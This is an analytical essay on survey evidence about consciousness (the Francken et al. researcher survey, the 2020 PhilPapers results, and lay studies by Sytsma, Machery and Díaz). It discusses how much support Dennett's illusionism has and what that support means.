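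In the survey by Francken and colleagues, 89.6 per cent said that Mary learns something new about colour vision when she leaves her black-and-white surroundings, the highest agreement on any general question about consciousness. They had described Mary as knowing "everything about colour vision", which makes it odd that she could learn more, and they admit that they should have written that she knew all the physical facts. Dennett had already argued that people give this answer because they have not really imagined her knowing everything, so the number who give it can't settle whether he was right.

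The researchers also disagreed about whether experience has content beyond what a person has cognitive access to, the question that separated Dennett from Block. A majority of 60.6 per cent thought it does. Those who liked the global workspace model were less likely to agree.

Francken and colleagues asked, too, whether each of ten theories was promising. These are the seven that came out highest.

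| Theory | What it says, roughly | Promising |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive processing | The brain constantly predicts its input, and experience reflects its best guess | 61.3% |
| Global workspace | Information is conscious when it is available across the brain | 58.0% |
| Higher-order theories | A state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in it | 53.8% |
| Integrated information | Consciousness depends on how far a system works as a unified whole | 44.9% |
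| Local recurrency (Lamme's) | Signals passing back and forth within sensory areas are enough | 39.2% |
| Sensorimotor | Perceiving is a skill of knowing how input changes as one moves | 33.6% |
| Multiple drafts (Dennett's) | The brain has no final, conscious version of events | 16.8% |

The figure for multiple drafts depends on how well known the theory is as well as how much support it has. Many people rated it neutral, probably because they did not know it well, and its average score was only slightly unfavourable. Quantum theories got a similar share of favourable ratings (14.3 per cent), but 53.9 per cent called them unpromising. Because the survey did not define "promising", predictive processing could come first even though few people had yet developed it into a theory of consciousness.

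Dennett might have claimed some of the support for the global workspace theory, since he regarded his own multiple drafts theory as a version of it, but the respondents apparently saw less of a connection. When Francken and colleagues analysed which theories the same people favoured, multiple drafts grouped with predictive processing and the sensorimotor theory, while the global workspace grouped with higher-order theories.

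An earlier online poll, *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science*, also found that people rated global workspace theory the most promising. Only about 40 per cent of its 249 respondents were experts on consciousness, and the poll was mostly about jobs, funding and the standing of the field.

### Do ordinary people have the philosophers' concept?

If qualia are a "theorist's illusion", as Dennett thought, people with no philosophical training might not think of experience as philosophers do. In 2010 the philosophers Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery tested something close to this by asking philosophers and non-philosophers whether a human and a robot could see red or feel pain. Both groups said the human could do both. Most philosophers said the robot could do neither, while non-philosophers tended to say it could see red but not feel pain.

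Sytsma and Machery concluded that philosophers group seeing red with feeling pain because there is something it is like to do each, and that non-philosophers don't. Non-philosophers seemed to go by whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) extended the study to another culture and argued that the concept of phenomenal consciousness is not widespread.

Chalmers and others reply that "seeing red" can mean just detecting red, as a camera might. Someone who says that a robot sees red in that sense may still think it has no experience of red. This seems a serious problem for the study, because the answers may reflect only how people use the verb "see".

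Rodrigo Díaz (2021), in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, assumed that people do have the concept and tested whether they think it raises a problem. He chose pain because it seemed the experience most likely to raise one. In his first study, people read that neuroscientists had found activity in a brain region called the dorsal posterior insula whenever somebody felt pain, and that its exact location determined whether the pain throbbed or stabbed. They then rated, from 1 to 6, how much they agreed that this activity fully explains the properties of pain, and how much they agreed that the feeling of pain "is just neural activity". They also rated matching statements about water and H₂O.

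In the second study, some people got the whole text, some got only the first half, and some got none of it. In the third, Díaz left out the mention of water and stressed that pain is subjective, that brain activity is objective, and that the relation between them is controversial. He recruited all the participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

| Study | People | Agreed that brain activity fully explains pain | Agreed that pain is just brain activity |
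|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58 | 81% | 79% |
| Second (varying information) | 64 | 81% | 77% |
| Third (question presented as controversial) | 60 | 47% | 57% |

In the first study, people were about as willing to identify pain with brain activity as water with H₂O. In the second they were somewhat less willing, though how much they had read made no clear difference. Willingness fell in the third study, which shows how much the answers depend on presentation. Even there, some of those who disagreed said only that brain science was at an early stage. Díaz and two other people often classified these explanations differently, so the numbers are rough, but he estimated that about a quarter of the whole group thought pain was something more than brain activity.

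In the fourth study, 119 people rated four statements, two of which asserted a gap between pain and the brain. Of these people, 41 per cent leaned towards seeing a gap, 48 per cent leaned against it and 11 per cent were in the middle. Those who thought the research was good and fairly complete were less likely to see a gap. A tendency to look inward made no significant difference.

Díaz concluded that few people see a hard problem, and that those who do are reacting to weak science, not to consciousness. The evidence for the second claim is doubtful, since people might call the research bad because they already think it could never explain a feeling. Díaz tried to rule this out by checking whether introspective people accounted for the effect, but he measured introspection by asking, for example, whether people find it useful to examine their feelings when solving personal problems. Someone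 who doesn't could still be vividly aware of a toothache.

Díaz's results are also not evidence that the public are illusionists. The texts he used described pains as feeling a certain way, and an identity theorist would agree that such a feeling is brain activity. To agree with Dennett, respondents would have to deny that pain has a felt quality, and he did not ask them about that.

In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), a more recent study from Princeton, participants rated the same statements about digestion and consciousness, including whether physical things are necessary and sufficient for each. They generally treated digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness, and those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul were more likely to consider it non-physical. This fits poorly with Díaz's first study, in which the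 results for pain were similar to those for water. The difference may arise because "consciousness" makes people think of the soul in a way that "pain" does not, and because Díaz's participants had just read that brain activity determines how a pain feels.

### Which answers can be compared

The share of consciousness researchers who thought an account of functions would leave something out is close to the 62.4 per cent of philosophers who accepted a hard problem in 2020. But the two questions differ, and the researchers' question may have confused some of them. The two groups' answers match better on which animals are conscious. Among the researchers, 61.5 per cent said that fish are and 26.2 per cent said that worms are, against 65.3 and 24.2 per cent in the PhilPapers Survey. This suggests that the two groups think alike about some things, but it doesn't show that their other answers are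 interchangeable.

The figures on zombies are not comparable because the questions were about different kinds of possibility. Of the researchers, 33.9 per cent thought zombies were possible given the actual laws of physics. The PhilPapers question was about metaphysical possibility, meaning whether zombies could exist even in a world with different laws. The public studies are even less comparable, since they asked participants about a particular pain or about digestion and did not offer a philosophical theory as an answer.

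None of these surveys offered illusionism as an answer, and no academic survey published since 2020 seems to do so. Francken and colleagues also did not ask the researchers they surveyed to choose between dualism and materialism, though they thought this choice probably affected several of the other answers.

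## What the survey figures say about Dennett's view

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 46 people chose eliminativism about consciousness, 4.5 per cent of those who answered. Philip Goff, who defends panpsychism, noted that it was the only theory of consciousness with fewer supporters than his own. In *Materialism Remains the Majority View…But Only Just!*, a post on his blog Conscience and Consciousness, he described it as "the view of Daniel Dennett and others that consciousness doesn't really exist". Dennett would have objected, since he said that consciousness exists but isn't what most people think it is. It is also doubtful that the 46 people who chose eliminativism are the people who agree with him.

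### Eliminativist or functionalist?

The survey didn't define "eliminativism" for respondents. PhilPeople, the website where they can publish their answers, offers a clue to what the word meant. For respondents who rated the theories one by one, its *My Survey Responses* page lists this option as "Eliminativism about phenomenal consciousness". That fits Dennett, who denied that phenomenal consciousness, as philosophers define it, exists. But the page also lists "Functionalism about phenomenal consciousness", and he was a functionalist about consciousness.

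Dennett combined the two in a Times Higher Education article, where he wrote that "once all the Easy Problems are solved, consciousness is explained" and that no qualia are left over. A follower could therefore honestly choose either answer, or both.

The website Reducing Suffering treats analytic functionalism, on which words like "pain" mean a state with certain causes and effects, as equivalent to eliminativism about qualia. Lewis, who said "yes and no" about qualia, held a view of this kind. Philosophers who agree with Dennett about almost everything may therefore describe themselves differently, and anyone who thinks of his view as a form of functionalism would probably have chosen functionalism in the survey.

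PhilPapers did not offer illusionism as an answer or list it among the extra answers it considered. An illusionist who agrees with Frankish that people are conscious may have disliked the word "eliminativism" and so chosen functionalism or written in another view.

The 46 may also include people who disagree with Dennett, such as those who only think the word "consciousness" is too vague for science.

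Goff noticed a similar problem in the figures for his own theory, panpsychism. Of 1,020 people, 77 chose it by name, yet only 22 of 1,092 accepted what looks like its central claim, that some particles are conscious. He suggested that people were thinking of brain research when they answered the question about particles, and of the hard problem when they chose a theory. Some panpsychists may also have thought that something other than particles is conscious.

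### Matching Dennett's views to the answers

No single survey answer captures Dennett's whole position, but most parts of it have a close match among the answers. Each of those answers could also have come from someone who disagrees with him about qualia.

| Dennett's view | Closest answer | Share | Others who could choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are no qualia | Consciousness: eliminativism | 4.5% | People who only want to drop the word "consciousness" |
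| Consciousness consists in what the brain does | Consciousness: functionalism | 33.0% | Functionalists who accept felt qualities |
| There is no hard problem | Hard problem: no | 29.8% | Identity theorists, and functionalists who accept felt qualities |
| Zombies are inconceivable | Zombies: inconceivable | 16.4% | Functionalists who think anything that works like a person must feel |
| Beliefs are real patterns in behaviour | Propositional attitudes: dispositional | 31.5% | Dualists about experience |
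| What a belief is about depends on the best interpretation | Grounds of intentionality: interpretational | 15.1% | Followers of Davidson |

The zombie answer is the least certain match for Dennett's view, because anyone who took his line "We're all zombies" literally would have to say that zombies are possible.

The 29.8 per cent who deny the hard problem do not necessarily share Dennett's view. That denial was central to his work, but people can deny the problem for other reasons. An identity theorist can believe in felt qualities, hold that they are brain states, and say that an identity needs no further explanation. Someone else may think the hard problem is badly stated and have no theory of consciousness.

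Three sets of public answers on PhilPeople show how the views can combine. One respondent is a functionalist, another is an identity theorist, and the third chose eliminativism.

| Question | Functionalist | Identity theorist | Eliminativist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | No | No | No answer listed |
| Zombies | Leans towards inconceivable | Leans towards conceivable but not possible | Inconceivable |
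| Propositional attitudes | Leans towards representational | Leans towards representational | Representational |
| Perceptual experience | Leans towards representationalism | Leans towards disjunctivism | Leans towards representationalism |

The functionalist agrees with Dennett about the hard problem and zombies but may not be a follower, because no survey question shows whether this person believes in felt qualities. The identity theorist denies the hard problem but finds zombies conceivable. The eliminativist accepts that there are beliefs, as Dennett did. Dennett's own answers, if he gave any, are not public. PhilPeople's *Daniel C. Dennett* describes him as not having been a registered user of the site.

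### How many people hold all of these views?

Separate percentages can't show how many people agree with Dennett on every question. Even if the same people had answered every question, and shares *a*, *b* and *c* of them gave three particular answers, the share who gave all three could be anywhere from *a* + *b* + *c* − 2 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smallest of *a*, *b* and *c*.

For Dennett, the three answers might be that there is no hard problem (29.8 per cent), that zombies are inconceivable (16.4 per cent), and that either functionalism or eliminativism alone is the right theory (340 of 1,020, or 33.3 per cent). The share of philosophers who give all three answers could then be anything from zero to 16.4 per cent. If the answers were independent, it would be about 0.298 × 0.164 × 0.333, or 1.6 per cent. The real figure is probably higher, because views about consciousness tend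 to go together. For example, accepting dualism correlates at 0.37 with accepting a hard problem and at 0.38 with thinking that zombies are possible.

Even the people in this overlap may believe in felt qualities. Estimating how many respondents agreed with Dennett about qualia requires knowing how many of the 301 people who chose only functionalism deny that experiences have felt qualities. If one in ten do, they and the eliminativists together make up about 7.5 per cent of respondents, and if half do, about 19 per cent. But anyone who agrees with Dennett throughout must find zombies inconceivable, and only about 16 per cent of respondents do. So the survey is compatible with a following of anywhere from a few per cent to about 16 per cent. It gives no support to the idea that most philosophers, or even most materialists, agreed with him.

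### How commentators read the results

Goff had hoped that support for physicalism would fall below 50 per cent, and was pleased that physicalism had "only just" kept its majority. He joked that English-speaking philosophers were slowly approaching the truth, but support for physicalism in comparable departments hardly changed between 2009 and 2020. He also took panpsychism's absence from the 2009 survey as a sign of progress since then, but that survey had no question about theories of consciousness.

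In *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), the blogger SelfAwarePatterns is surprised that panpsychism and eliminativism have so few supporters when they get so much attention. He is a functionalist who denies that there is a hard problem, so he agrees with Dennett on two of the points in the table, but he doesn't count himself among the eliminativists. Philosophers may discuss these views at length because they are extreme and clearly stated, and because philosophers want to refute them.

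Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, writes that most philosophers and theorists think consciousness is purely physical and that a significant minority do not. That fits the survey, though the survey's majority is slim. It is also compatible with a great deal of disagreement among physicalists, nearly all of whom declined to call themselves eliminativists.

### Should low support count against the view?

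People who can't judge a question for themselves usually do well to follow those who have studied it. Philosophers of mind have spent years on the arguments for and against qualia. If Dennett's case convinces very few of them, that is some reason to suspect a flaw in it, even for a reader who can't identify one.

The Marquis de Condorcet gave this kind of reasoning a mathematical form in 1785. If a large group answers a yes-or-no question, and each person judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is almost certain to be right. If 1,001 people each have a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. Dennett thought that people's intuitions about consciousness systematically mislead them, so he could accept the theorem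 but deny that philosophers meet its conditions.

The respondents also probably didn't reach their views independently. Most were analytic philosophers working in English, because, as PhilPapers explained in its planning document, many other traditions are so different that the questions would make little sense to their members. Analytic philosophers working in English tend to read the same papers and learn from teachers with similar training, so a thousand respondents provide much less evidence than a thousand people who had each worked out an answer alone.

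It also isn't obvious that philosophers' opinions move towards the truth over time. For this reason, Bourget and Chalmers declined to defend their surveys by arguing that philosophers' views are a guide to the truth. Their defence included the surveys' value to future historians and the fact that philosophers already appeal to what their colleagues think, for example when deciding which views to take seriously. In a 2015 paper, Chalmers argued that philosophers have agreed on the answers to their big questions much less than scientists have on theirs.

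In the 2020 survey, no theory of consciousness had the support of more than a third of those who answered, so if low support were enough to discredit a theory, it would count against all of them to some extent. Asked how much progress philosophy makes, 46.6 per cent of respondents said a little and 41.7 per cent said a lot.

In 1978 Dennett himself appealed to common opinion when he wrote that philosophers widely regarded dualism as "a cliff over which to push one's opponents" and not as a serious view. He quoted the remark in 1993 and said it had been true, but added that a cliff is better examined than ignored. In 2020 there were nearly five times as many dualists as eliminativists. Philosophers should not dismiss either view for being unpopular. If unpopularity was a reason to dismiss dualism in 1978, it would be a reason to dismiss eliminativism now. A philosopher answering a reader's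 question on AskPhilosophers guessed that most of his colleagues found eliminative materialism implausible, but said the arguments for and against it matter far more than how many people hold it.

### Which specialists?

If expert opinion does count, it matters whose opinion it is. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the answers by field for departments comparable to those in the 2009 survey.

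| Group | Eliminativism | Functionalism | No hard problem | Zombies inconceivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers | 4% | 33% | 33% | 15% |
| Philosophers of mind | 2% | 38% | 34% | 20% |
| Philosophers of cognitive science | 12% | 40% | 50% | 24% |

Five of 43 philosophers of cognitive science supported eliminativism, compared with two of 95 philosophers of mind. Support looks about six times as high in the first group, but both counts are small and some people may belong to both groups. Wilson's method gives ranges of about 5 to 25 per cent for philosophers of cognitive science and 1 to 7 per cent for philosophers of mind.

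Half of the philosophers of cognitive science denied that there is a hard problem. A supporter of Dennett could say that their opinion should carry more weight because they know the most about the brain. An opponent could reply that people who already expect science to explain the mind are more likely to go into that field, and we can't tell from the survey whether these philosophers had that expectation before they entered it.

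### Dennett's explanation of the resistance

Dennett thought he could explain why so many able people rejected his view. In his entry in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), he nominated the hard problem of consciousness for retirement. He accepted that philosophers' thought experiments are very good at producing the intuition that zombies are conceivable, and that people then infer that there is a hard problem no theory in neuroscience could address. He thought this belief distorts scientists' imaginations when they theorize about consciousness. In 2001 he had already called the hard problem a theorist's illusion that called for therapy rather than a revolution in science.

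The online discussion *What is Dennett's point against Strawson?* quotes a passage from the 2018 exchange between the two philosophers in which Dennett called people's sense of direct acquaintance with qualia "a philosopher's illusion". If he was right, a survey of philosophers polls the people most exposed to the mistake, and their agreement shows how widely it has spread.

The survey offers a rough test of this explanation. If the thought experiments create the illusion, the people who work with them most should be the most affected. In the departments in the table above, 62 per cent of philosophers of mind accepted a hard problem, compared with 58 per cent of all philosophers. Philosophers of mind were slightly more likely to find zombies conceivable (68 per cent to 64 per cent), but also more likely to find them inconceivable, because fewer were undecided. They were less likely to think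 that zombies are possible (17 per cent to 22 per cent). These differences are small and inconsistent, so they give Dennett's explanation little support. They don't refute it either, since all the respondents were philosophers and most had probably met the zombie argument as students.

Strawson answered that such an illusion would itself be an experience, which illusionists deny. A critic who sides with them on this can still object that the explanation is too convenient. Supporters of almost any unpopular theory can say their opponents are under an illusion, and the claim is persuasive only if they have independent evidence for it.

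Tartaglia's argument in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* suggests another explanation of the low figure. If there is no tenable position between illusionism and giving up physicalism, many of the 900 physicalists in the survey hold an untenable view, and some should become illusionists while others should give up physicalism. Loar and Papineau would say that their position is tenable.

The weight of low support depends on how likely philosophers would be to accept Dennett's view if it were true. In terms of probability, a reader should multiply the odds they give the view by

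P(low support, if the view is true) / P(low support, if the view is false).

Suppose that, before seeing the survey, a reader gives illusionism a 25 per cent chance of being true, and thinks it would have a 95 per cent chance of low support if it were false. Most theories that experts have debated for thirty years would be unlikely to have low support if they were true. If the reader puts that chance at 10 per cent for illusionism, the survey lowers the theory's probability from 25 per cent to about 3 per cent. But if illusionism is true, the illusion is strong, so the theory might have an 80 per cent chance of low support anyway. In that case, its probability falls only to about 22 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the survey's effect on a reader's confidence depends heavily on whether the reader accepts Dennett's explanation of the resistance.

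Low support doesn't count in Dennett's favour in either case, since his opponents expect it too. To justify the higher number, illusionists need to show in detail how the brain produces such a strong conviction that experiences have felt qualities. Nobody has done this yet.
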